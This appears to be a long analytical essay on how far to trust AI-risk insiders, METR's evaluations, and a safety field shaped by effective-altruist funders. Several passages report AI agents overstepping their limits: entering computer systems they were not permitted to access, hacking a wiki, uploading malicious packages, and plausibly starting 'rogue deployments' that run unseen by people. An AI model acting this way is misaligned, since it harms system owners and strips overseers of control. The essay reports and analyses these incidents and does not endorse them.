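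Even a survey of staff may be poor evidence of how dangerous AI is. In a risk report published in February 2026, Anthropic relied partly on a survey about its employees' use of its models. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, thought the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of the small sample, the framing and coarseness of the questions, and earlier research showing that people answer such surveys inaccurately. If employees find it hard to judge how AI affects their own work, their estimates of extinction risk warrant even more caution.

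Advocates reply that insiders deserve extra credence because they speak against their own interests. People rarely say damaging things about themselves or their employer unless they believe them. Coxon gave up his job, and Marcus, who disagrees with him about extinction, calls what followed attempted character assassination. Opponents spread falsehoods about how long he had worked at Anthropic and called him a Democratic operative without real evidence. Hubinger took a different risk by criticising his employer's readiness while still working there. Hall writes in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that no public relations team would have approved his post, though critics who regard such warnings as marketing would disagree.

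This reply mostly shows that the witnesses are sincere, which Marcus and Ball already accept. It is more useful when the speaker admits a fact that he can be expected to know. Hubinger works on alignment at Anthropic, so he should know whether the company has a plan for aligning a superintelligence, and he said that it doesn't. If an engineer says that her firm has no plan for keeping a bridge up in a high wind, people should worry about the bridge whether or not they trust her estimate of the chance that it will fall. Newspapers and television gave far more attention to Hubinger's 10% estimate, but his admission was better evidence. The admission doesn't show whether Anthropic will have a plan by the time it needs one.

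### What will happen to the world

Marcus agrees with Coxon about the labs, but he sees less reason to think that people at these companies have broad expertise in how the world works. Even if machines were superintelligent, wanted to take over and couldn't be unplugged, someone would still have to explain how this would kill every human being. Marcus says he has never seen anyone who warns of extinction give a sophisticated explanation. He complains that they imagine a war between humans and machines without knowing anything about war.

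Marcus's complaint concerns lethality, and Coxon would have learned almost nothing about that from three years of training models. The same objection applies to Marcus, who is not a military expert either. He has a stronger case for denying that AI will kill everyone by 2030, because he can argue from AI's capability and goals, where his own expertise is more relevant. He thinks that machines aren't superintelligent yet and won't be trying to take over any time soon. But "any time soon" is a forecast about AI progress, and most such forecasts have recently underestimated its speed.

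Ball (2026) makes a similar objection in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*. When CNN asked Coxon for a scenario that could lead to extinction, Coxon told viewers to think about the recent hacking by an OpenAI model. Ball replies that he could have made up that story himself, with no inside knowledge. In CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"*, Coxon compares the development of AI to *Terminator*, which doesn't take inside knowledge either. A television interview is a poor test of what someone knows, but viewers who believed Coxon about extinction because he had worked at Anthropic were giving him credit for knowledge he hadn't used.

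Ball also asks why nobody seemed curious how Hubinger arrived at his number, which looked "plucked out of thin air". He adds that probabilities don't work that way. This is too strong, since forecasters with good track records often rely on judgement too. But Hubinger gave no reasons in his post for choosing 10% over 1% or 50%.

News coverage also confused two different periods. Coxon spoke of the end of the decade, a little over four years away, and gave no probability. Hubinger put the risk at "more than" 10% over ten years. A viewer who heard both claims might easily have taken 10% as the chance of dying by 2030. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would mean about 1% a year, or a little over 4% by the end of 2030. A 4% chance that everyone will be dead in four years would still be an emergency. The figure for 2030 would be lower if the danger grows as AI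 improves, but Hubinger's own figure could be higher, since he said "more than" 10%.

Ball goes further than Marcus and argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable as commentators. He thinks technology companies have cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions no one else can understand, and have come to believe it themselves. He also thinks they talk about AI agents as if these were a natural phenomenon, like a virus, which draws attention away from the companies that made them.

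This could well distort how insiders imagine the future. People who are admired for their intelligence, and whose job is to produce more of it, may overrate what intelligence alone can do. But Ball doesn't compare insiders' judgement with anyone else's, and the available comparisons are less favourable to his argument. In Benjamin Todd's comparison, for example, the heads of AI companies did better than superforecasters and the public. Working in the industry seems to have helped them, at least in predicting the speed of technical progress.

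Ball's criticism is stronger for claims about how AI will affect the rest of society, and he applies it to promised benefits as well as threats. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, has forecast that AI could eliminate all disease in a decade or so, which dismayed people who develop drugs. A government that doubts lab employees' claims about extinction should be equally doubtful of their employers' promises of cures.

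### Security engineers and the summer's break-ins

Coxon told *Wired* that recent incidents had helped persuade him to speak. During security tests in 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic had got into real computer systems they were not supposed to access. According to Hall, Coxon and Hubinger see these break-ins as early signs of a possible catastrophe, while some security engineers see a faster version of a problem they have worked on for decades.

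Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits, told Hall that the incidents so far "have generally been security incidents". If the immediate danger is agents reaching systems they shouldn't, he thinks better security may be the more attainable place to start. Melanie Mitchell, whom Ball cites, says that OpenAI lacked proper security measures and that its staff could have switched the model off at any time if they had been paying attention.

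The engineers have a good claim to expertise on this subject because their daily work is containing intruders and programs. Coxon specialized in pre-training, so a legislator who wants to know how the agents got through should probably listen to Dinaburg first.

But some of the engineers offer no reassurance. Dinaburg declined to predict the future and said that alignment looks much harder than his own field. Nidhi Aggarwal, the chief product officer of HackerOne, another security company, described 10,000 agents working together and said that a smart, motivated collective will eventually "figure out a way". Existing defences were developed against human attackers, who, as Hall points out, need to sleep.

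A security failure doesn't rule out an alignment failure, because a lapse that lets a model misbehave doesn't explain why the model did so. In July, Anthropic described three of its incidents as failures of operations more than of alignment. In September, after finding a fourth, it emphasised the models' biased reasoning and recklessness, while accepting that badly configured tests had given them the opportunity. Anthropic's staff had the records of what their models did and still changed their emphasis within two months, which suggests that seeing the evidence first-hand doesn't make its meaning obvious.

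On 30 September, METR published written testimony to the Senate by its president, Chris Painter, about the OpenAI incident and the risks from AI agents across the industry. This gave senators the view of someone who studied frontier models closely but did not work for the company that had built them.

### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

Insiders can also reply that they have seen more than their critics have. The companies have systems more capable than those they sell, and can run them with far more computing power than any customer can use. An outsider who judges AI by the public models may be several months behind.

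Coxon didn't let the public share this advantage. Forlini complains that he published no emails or screenshots, named no dangerous project and gave no example of an executive ignoring a warning. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting". There may be good reasons for such silence. The Right to Warn signatories accepted that companies could protect trade secrets, and that staff should first use a proper anonymous channel if one existed. But an employee who follows those rules can tell the public that he is alarmed without being able to show why, so listeners have to decide whether to trust him.

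Evaluators who don't work for the companies offer a partial way around this problem. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), AI agents working inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs on its own without people knowing. This claim is more precise than Coxon's.

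METR spent 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, a small team reviewed data on released and unreleased models, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

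The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz took METR's alarm as support for the insiders. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he points out that people with access to secret information had already been "shouting from the rooftops" that the situation was grim, and asks why anyone was surprised when METR looked at the information and was alarmed too. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so on this question anyone who simply believed the insiders would have predicted better than a group of careful evaluators.

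The secret data may have changed the estimate less than this suggests. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had already published an estimate of at least 1.5 times the earlier pace. According to Mowshowitz, adding recent internal models raised a later estimate only from about 1.7 to about 1.9. The internal models mattered more as evidence against the view that progress had jumped once, with the release of Anthropic's Mythos model, and had otherwise continued at its old rate. A sceptic could argue for that view from the public models alone, but it was much harder to defend once the unreleased models were included.

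Readers can't examine most of the evidence behind METR's conclusions. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk and to disclose whether its findings depended on anything redacted. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

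METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. The conclusion therefore depends on how the evaluators weighed ambiguous evidence, which outsiders can't reassess because they can't see it. The redactions would matter less if the evidence pointed clearly in one direction, because readers could then trust METR to report it.

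The public evidence is less conclusive. Lorica reports that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. The lowest estimate is hardly an acceleration at all. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which outsiders would most need to judge whether the acceleration will continue. Mowshowitz thinks METR is hinting that the full case is stronger than the published one. It may be, but readers can't tell whether the hidden case is strong or merely impressed the people who saw it.

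METR's willingness to disagree with Anthropic is a reason to give it some trust, since evaluators who depend on a company for access have a reason to be polite. In October 2025, METR (2025) judged the company's redactions to an earlier report justified on balance. A year later, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was more critical of a different report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

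In the same review, METR saw extensive non-public data and still thought the risk from the July models was low. That counts against the idea that Anthropic is secretly holding a machine able to kill everyone. Coxon said in TMZ's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026) that AI wasn't yet a threat to humanity's survival, and his warning is about later systems. Company files may contain forecasts about those systems and early signs of how they will behave, but not observations of them, because they don't exist yet.

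In late November Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons committee responsible for business and technology, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. White said the missing material was commercially sensitive and useful to other developers, and accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Anthropic's concern about other developers is reasonable if faster AI research is dangerous, because publishing a method for speeding it up would spread the danger. But secrecy also protects the company from competitors, and outsiders can't tell which motive explains which redaction.

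Byrne (2026) wrote back the same day to ask for a copy in confidence by 11 December. He argued that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the material, but not to keep it from a parliamentary committee. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to go further and subpoena it. Either step would let elected representatives question METR about its reasoning and ask other specialists for a second opinion. Everyone else would still have to rely on other people's accounts of the evidence, but no longer only on those of METR and the company it had investigated.

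## Funding, institutions and who certifies the experts

METR is independent of Anthropic but recruits from the same small community. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier labs. It has also hired people from 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to effective altruists, and from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the best-known funder of AI safety work. These ties don't make METR's findings wrong, and METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. But a legislator who asks METR for an expert opinion is also relying on the donors, mentors and employers who decided who got the chance to become an expert.

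### How a newcomer becomes an expert

The organiser of a campus reading group on AI risk may mainly hope that new members will recruit others. *Now What?*, a post about field-building (deliberate work to create a research field), describes the "classic EA pyramid scheme argument" that anyone who brings in two people like themselves has doubled their impact. The post adds that if everyone did this, nobody would be left to do the research. New members may also learn the conclusions about AI risk before they understand the arguments for them. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, written from inside the movement, raises the concern that some newcomers are confused but "walk away regardless believing the conclusions".

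Next she applies for a training fellowship such as MATS, which pairs new researchers with mentors. Transformer reports that applications rose about twentyfold in three years and that getting in is now nearly as hard as getting into Harvard. A place is a real distinction, but the mentors award it for promise as a researcher and don't test whether the field is right about the future.

*From Paperclips to Bombs* describes how LessWrong moderators read every newcomer's first contribution and how users vote posts up or down, with some users' votes counting for more than others'. Researchers who want to join the more selective Alignment Forum have to win "significant trust" from existing members, and a professional job in alignment isn't enough to get in.

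A grant, a prize or a post at an institute lets a researcher work on extinction risk from AI full time, and a placement programme may put her in a Senate office for a year or two. A journalist who needs a comment on AI will then find someone with a title and government experience. If the journalist writes for Transformer, the two may share a funder, since Coefficient Giving is also that publication's main funder.

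A researcher with five or six honours on her CV may be very good at her job, and nobody who chose her for them needs to have been dishonest. But a stranger may take each honour for an independent judgement. If the same few donors and mentors were behind most of them, together they are worth little more than one. The people who chose her also didn't have to find out whether AI will cause extinction.

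### Two studies of how the field grew

Shazeda Ahmed, who studies technology and society, and four colleagues investigated this process in *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, published in the journal First Monday in April 2024. Ahmed said in *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink that the team began in 2022 by looking at whom Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund supported and which jobs 80,000 Hours recommended. They then analysed four sites where the AI safety community forms and spreads its beliefs: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions.

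Ahmed and colleagues concluded that several overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk had merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Recruitment and research supported each other, because forum readers became researchers and produced more work to discuss on the forums. Members had also spread into technology companies, universities and policy organisations, so the community's influence didn't depend on any one donor. The community carried on after the Future Fund closed in 2022, when Bankman-Fried's business collapsed.

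UC Santa Cruz (2025), announcing a later talk by Ahmed, asked how speculation about AGI went from a niche thought experiment to something policymakers treat as inevitable. Ahmed attributes much of this change to money, and doubted on the podcast that these ideas would have reached the public without hundreds of millions of dollars in philanthropy. But Ahmed also found most interviewees "very earnest" and denied that they had distorted the institutions they used, since think tanks, polls and fellowships have always worked this way for other causes.

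The study is useful as a description, and *Whose Safety?* still relies on it for the point that safety researchers share methods and overlapping funders. But because it doesn't examine other communities in depth, it can't show that AI safety depends more on shared money and mutual trust than AI ethics or string theory does. It also can't separate the effect of money from the effect of events. Ahmed says that many sceptics on the edges of the community became very concerned when they saw what ChatGPT could do, a change that didn't require donor funding.

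In *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025) compare three causes that effective altruists support: tropical diseases, cultured meat (grown from cells) and AI safety. They combined three earlier projects, with 55, 76 and 46 interviews, and then did 40 more, 15 of them about AI safety. In all three areas, they found effective altruists using their own rankings and estimates to claim the authority to judge fields in which they had not trained. One interviewee told them that "everybody is self-taught", but thought people had largely made up for it. Scientists and entrepreneurs working on cultured meat were more critical. One complained of people who sit in a room and decide how to spend research money "when they're not experts in the space".

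In 2012 Giving What We Can, an effective altruist organisation, revised its estimate of the good that deworming pills do because outside reviewers had found significant errors in the data behind it. AI safety, another effective altruist cause, has no trials of that kind for reviewers to check. Taillandier and colleagues argue that effective altruists saw the main challenge in AI safety as producing the experts in the first place.

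Holden Karnofsky, who severely criticised Yudkowsky's institute (now MIRI) in 2012, later led Open Philanthropy. The funder changed its mind about both the institute and AI safety in 2015, after what it called a "shallow investigation" that consisted of informal talks with researchers and investors who had publicly raised the alarm about global catastrophes. In 2016 Karnofsky wrote that no academic or other field could count as "the locus of relevant expertise" on the risks of advanced AI, and that he knew of nobody who had clearly thought harder about them than Bostrom or the staff of MIRI. By 2023 Open Philanthropy had given $14 million to MIRI and $30 million to OpenAI, then a non-profit.

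Karnofsky was candid, and probably right that no existing field was responsible for the question. But talking to people who have already raised the alarm is a poor way to find out whether it is justified, because those who looked into the danger and found little to worry about had no reason to say so publicly.

### What donors' money does to opinion

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that money on this scale distorts research. *Epistemics (Part 1: Introduction)* (Thorstad 2023) mentions prizes of $100,000 for papers at a single conference symposium and $1.5 million for short arguments about the risks of AI. Donors can also buy prestige for a movement that relies largely on blog posts by paying for institutes at leading universities. The Future of Humanity Institute fits this description fairly well, since it had Oxford's name but an unenthusiastic host faculty.

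Thorstad also thinks that donors change which topics scholars study and which opinions they publish. A philosopher who would rather work on something else may take a job on existential risk because it involves no teaching. Some scholars may adjust their conclusions to please a funder. But opinion can move towards the funder's view even if everyone is sincere, because donors reward work they find convincing.

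Funding plausibly influences which topics researchers study, but that isn't necessarily a distortion. A computer science professor told Taillandier and colleagues that if he spent more time on AI safety, "I would stop getting funding," and that he couldn't support as many students. In his department, funding was steering people away from the subject. A donor who funds work on a neglected question may introduce a bias that offsets an existing one.

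There is less evidence that funding affects opinions. Thorstad calls his points sketches and offers no count like the one Goldman cites for cancer drugs, in which company-sponsored studies reached far fewer unfavourable conclusions. Some funded critics have also said that the field does its work badly. Ben Garfinkel attacked deference to Yudkowsky while working at an institute with millions of pounds from Open Philanthropy, and Transformer published its complaint about insularity with Coefficient Giving as its main funder. But Garfinkel still considered the existential risk from misaligned AI serious, though he put it at only a few per cent this century, and Transformer's complaint is about how the field does research. Neither example shows that a funded critic can say the work isn't needed.

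### Fellows in Washington

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) described the arrangement in Fortune, in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. The three senators helping Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, lead on AI legislation each had one of these fellows, as did Senator Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security. Many of Politico's sources saw a conflict of interest, and critics feared that the focus on long-term risks would divert Congress from rules that would bind technology companies now.

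The Horizon Institute for Public Service trains fellows and places them in government, which is legal because a 1970 law lets non-profits pay for people to work there. Horizon had received $2.9 million in seed money from Open Philanthropy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I* presents the case for Horizon, that lawmakers failed to keep up with social media and the gig economy and need people who understand the next technology. Most of Horizon's fellows had a background in AI or biotechnology.

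Ben Buchanan, an AI adviser in the Biden White House who joined the government under the same law, defended his appointment in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, which examined Open Philanthropy's ties to the administration. He said that he followed every ethics rule and answered only to the President and senior staff, and that President Trump has also used the law to hire AI experts. The article also reports that Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder behind Open Philanthropy, moved a stake in Anthropic worth roughly $500 million to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

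These are reasonable answers to a charge of corruption, but the fellows' expertise is a separate problem. A fellow with a background in machine learning can tell a senator what a language model is and which claims about it are nonsense, but that doesn't make the fellow an authority on extinction risk. An office that needed outside help to understand AI will have trouble noticing where the fellow's knowledge stops.

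Success in persuading governments does not show that a group of experts is right. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) lists five conditions, taken from the political scientist Mai'a Cross, that help such a group to persuade: the issue is uncertain and prominent; the experts have access to decision-makers; they get involved early, while the questions are still technical; they have respected data and aims that suit existing institutions; and they seem credible and are more united than their rivals. A group could meet all five conditions and still be mistaken, and the need for unity gives its members a reason to keep their disagreements quiet.

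A dispute over President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI shows how hard influence is to measure. According to a letter of complaint to the RAND Corporation, a think tank, on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, the order contained all six policies that a RAND official had recommended to Congress. RAND said it had only made initial recommendations for some provisions, while Politico reported that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts. The drafts don't show whether RAND persuaded the administration, since an administration may ask for help from people who already agree with it.

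Defenders of the fellowships point out that the technology industry does the same things with more money. Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers* cites a December 2023 Politico report that Microsoft, Google and other companies were supporting a programme that had put six AI researchers in Senate offices. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) describes an earlier case in which the philanthropy of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, indirectly paid staff in the White House science office. Five big technology companies spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, though only part of that can have been for lobbying on AI. ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* counts 460 organisations lobbying on AI in 2023, almost three times as many as the year before. Lawmakers and lobbyists considered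 the industry's campaign a success because no bill to regulate AI was advancing.

This is a good reply to anyone who thought worried donors had taken over Washington. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about experts, because companies lobby on many subjects and mostly don't pay people to study extinction. Effective altruists dominate the funding for that work. Coefficient Giving alone has put more than $205 million since January 2024 into groups working on what it calls "navigating transformative AI".

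Donors considered more than how alarmed someone was about AI. A comment on *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA*, a discussion among effective altruists, cites the activist Holly Elmore's complaint that many of the movement's institutions wouldn't fund public campaigns for a pause in AI development because they feared losing influence. If Elmore is right, the money went to people who were worried about AI and acceptable to those in power, and the public heard less from others who were worried.

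By 2026 the two sides were also fighting over elections. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 439* describes a congressional primary in Manhattan as a "proxy war between different Silicon Valley AI factions" and urges readers to support the pro-safety one. AI companies spent millions to defeat Alex Bores as part of the same fight. Campaign money can decide who writes the laws on AI but has no bearing on who understands it, and a win for either side in November would not have been evidence about the risk of extinction.

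### The circle

The accusation that a field's funders choose its experts, who then confirm what the funders believed, has five steps:

1. A donor comes to believe that AI may well cause human extinction.
2. The donor mostly funds people who find this plausible.
3. The grants lead to posts, publications and titles, which outsiders use to recognise experts.
4. Outsiders consult the experts, who tell them that AI may well cause extinction.
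5. The donor and the outsiders treat this agreement as new evidence and give the field more money and attention.

Funded experts might agree that the danger is serious whether or not it is real, because donors influence who becomes a funded expert. Suppose 200 of 1,000 young researchers think the danger is serious, and donors fund half of those 200 and one in twenty of the others. That makes 100 worried experts and 40 unworried ones, so 71% of the funded experts are worried. If stronger evidence had persuaded 300 of the 1,000, the same funding rates would produce 150 worried experts and 35 unworried ones, or 81%. An outsider who hears only from funded experts will find a large majority either way. The more informative difference is in the share of all 1,000 researchers who are worried, which is 20% in the first case and 30% in the second, but the outsider doesn't hear from most of them.

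The history of the field only partly fits this pattern. Taillandier and colleagues recount that in 2011 Karnofsky already agreed with Yudkowsky's institute that AI was an existential risk, but declined to recommend a grant to the institute. Open Philanthropy made AI safety a priority only in 2015. Hinton and Bengio became famous for their work on neural networks, not through effective altruist grants. Most of the thousands of researchers who answered AI Impacts' surveys don't specialise in safety, yet their median estimate of the risk was still 5%. The pattern can therefore explain why safety specialists are much more worried than other AI researchers, but not why the other researchers are worried at all.

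Ordinary academic fields also choose their own members. Physicists examine physics students, referee each other's papers and advise governments on which physicists to fund. As Goldman points out, any credential rests on the agreement of earlier experts. Critics of the AI industry make a similar complaint about computer science as a whole. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who argue that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what mainstream computer science publications can say. (Burrell and Metcalf edited the special issue in which Ahmed's study appeared, so its authors, too, were writing for editors who shared some of their concerns.)

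Outside checks protect physics, because people who have never met a physicist will notice if a bridge falls down or an eclipse comes late. Physics also has many funders with different aims, and a physicist who overturns an accepted theory becomes famous. Medicine is less secure, but a patient's death counts against a treatment no matter who paid for the trial. In fields without such checks, practitioners can go on agreeing with each other for a very long time, as astrologers have.

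Many AI safety researchers join the field because they believe advanced AI threatens human survival, but whether it does is also the question many outsiders want them to answer. Cancer research doesn't raise this concern because nobody disputes that cancer exists. One graduate student told Taillandier and colleagues that arguments for AI safety had at first seemed to conflict with what he knew about machine learning. He changed his mind after thinking more about population ethics, the study of how much the welfare of future people matters. Concern for future people may be a good reason to choose a career, but it doesn't make the danger any more likely.

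### Working outside peer review

Universities try to catch shared mistakes through peer review, in which independent specialists read a paper anonymously and can stop a journal from publishing it. Thorstad complains that effective altruists publish much of their work in blog posts, forums and foundation reports without peer review. When they do commission reviews, he writes, the reviewers often share their outlook, have published little and can't reject the work. Authors who mostly cite each other's posts may also create a false impression of consensus.

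Safety researchers reasonably answer that peer review in computer science works badly. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier "is like three years in the rest of the world". Overworked reviewers increasingly have ChatGPT do their reviews. Researchers across machine learning now post papers online before peer review, so safety researchers are not unusual in doing so.

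David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, has listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing at ordinary machine learning venues. They said they were already working with everyone they wanted to reach, didn't know how to write such papers, and were too busy. Researchers who already work with everyone they want to reach are unlikely to hear unfamiliar objections.

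Transformer argues that this insularity has caused problems. Researchers in language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a neural network, keep rediscovering existing methods because they don't engage with the mainstream literature. Another group of researchers compares studies of "scheming" AI to the ape language research of fifty years ago, in which scientists who badly wanted apes to talk read too much into their signs. These researchers take the risk of scheming seriously, but worry that a small, close-knit set of authors who expect AI to go rogue will see rogue behaviour too easily.

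The frontier labs have the opposite bias. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set "a much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI will be than for claims about its downsides. A researcher who leaves a lab for a non-profit escapes that pressure but then depends on the non-profit's donors.

In July 2026 Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University proposed a code of eight principles for safety research in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*. The principles include independent verification and a structured record of what remains uncertain, and they come with a scoring guide that journals, funders and labs could use. The code allows different levels of disclosure, so researchers can withhold dangerous or confidential details and still publish the rest. It is meant to let outsiders inspect and challenge the evidence, and Navaie doesn't claim that it could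 certify an AI system as safe.

As a pilot, Navaie checked ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their own limitations properly, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. With such a small sample, the true share of alignment papers that cite such a check could be as high as 28%. The test is a little harsh on papers with new results, which other teams haven't had time to replicate. A better test would follow the papers for a few years and count how many of their claims other teams had checked. Without the same figures for ordinary machine learning papers, it is hard to say how much worse alignment research is.

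### A captured field or a young one

Advocates reply, correctly, that where a belief comes from doesn't show that it is false. Some of the field's ideas can now be studied independently of their origins. Roytburg and Miller connect research on reward hacking, in which a system games its measure of success, with scenarios that Yudkowsky had imagined. Anyone with access to a model can now look for reward hacking, whatever they think of Yudkowsky or his donors. But a legislator who can't check a claim has to judge it by who is making it, so it matters a good deal how that person came to be consulted.

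They also reply that they built their own institutions because universities wouldn't help. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics regarded alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies interpretability at Harvard, compared their attitude to the suspicion people feel towards "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". So the field may have had no way to start except as a small group with a few sympathetic donors. That excuse is weaker now that safety is, in Saphra's words, a "super, super hot topic" and plenty of computer science students want to work on it.

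A young field and a captured one can look the same for years, because both have few funders, members who all know each other and hardly any qualified outsiders. The difference should become visible when somebody reaches an unwelcome conclusion. If a funded researcher concluded that the risk of extinction was negligible, published the argument and kept getting grants and invitations, that would be good evidence against capture. Donors could test for capture themselves by paying able sceptics to look for the weakest step in the case for extinction risk and letting people outside the movement judge the results. They could also publish how often they turn down sceptical proposals that outside reviewers rated highly.

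Another sign is whether donors and researchers give up on ideas that don't work. GiveWell stopped listing a deworming charity among its top recommendations in 2022. In AI safety, Google DeepMind has pulled back from some of its work on mechanistic interpretability, which the field's funders favour. This is mildly encouraging, although DeepMind is a company with its own reasons for moving staff.

The best evidence on whether the field is captured would come from researchers with other funders and no ties to the movement repeating its main experiments. They can already do this for claims about how current models behave, if the companies give them access. They can't do it for the claim that such behaviour will one day end in extinction, so for now the field's views on that question can't show whether it is captured or just young.

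## The charge that talk of extinction serves the AI industry

Donors may gain from talk of extinction, but many critics think AI companies gain the most, because a machine that might end the world sounds powerful enough to be worth buying. On this view, the public has let the industry choose the main question about its own products.

People who make this charge usually combine four claims: that warnings of extinction advertise AI, that they distract from harms AI already does, that they help large firms get the laws they want, and that they make the builders of AI the only people anyone consults about it. Each claim needs its own evidence, and evidence for one sometimes counts against another.

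### A frightening product

Lee Vinsel, who studies science and technology, coined the term "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that exaggerates a technology's power and so helps the companies that sell it, according to *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (Phillips, 2026), an article in the socialist magazine Jacobin. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna are the best-known critics to apply the idea to warnings of extinction. Their 2025 book, *The AI Con*, calls "Doomers" and "Boosters" two sides of the same coin, because both believe that AI is inevitable and will be autonomous and powerful. *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026) says that politicians who repeat the warnings are falling for "the narrative of Big Tech".

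Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in a share sale in November 2026. Its prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports. The sale seems to support the charge that talk of extinction serves the industry, but a prospectus lists whatever might go wrong partly to protect the company from lawsuits, and nobody can tell from the share price whether investors bought because of the warning or in spite of it.

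The better evidence for the charge is about recruitment. Nolan reports that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough, and that most of the company's early employees came from the AI safety community. Fear of AI therefore helped to build a company worth over a trillion dollars, whether or not anyone intended it to.

Companies have been less keen to publicise actual accidents. Futrelle (2026) writes in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* that OpenAI had to acknowledge that its agents had hacked a German wiki after Reuters reported it. When researchers found that the agents had also uploaded some 2,000 malicious packages to RubyGems, a store of code that programmers share, OpenAI insisted that the agents' actions were "benign". A company that wanted to sell its products through fear would have described these events as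 more alarming. The criti-hype claim fits vague warnings about future systems much better than it fits reports of what current ones have done.

### Attention for present harms

Timnit Gebru told *Wired* that all the doom talk is "meant to distract us", in an interview that Bender and colleagues recommend. Experiments can show how such warnings affect an audience more easily than they can show what the people giving them intend.

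*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) describes three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the items would differ only in content. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter, though only the 4,800 Americans in the last experiment were asked all three questions.

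The extinction stories raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause such a disaster by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't lower the same rating for immediate harms, and in the first experiment they raised it by 0.18 points. Even after reading the stories, people considered the immediate harms more likely.

One result went the other way, in the second experiment, where people who had read the extinction stories rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if the stories had no effect, three or four would still be expected to pass the usual statistical test by chance, so they corrected for the number of tests. After the correction, the fall narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051). It didn't recur in the last experiment, where the reported figures make a fall of more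 than about 0.2 points unlikely.

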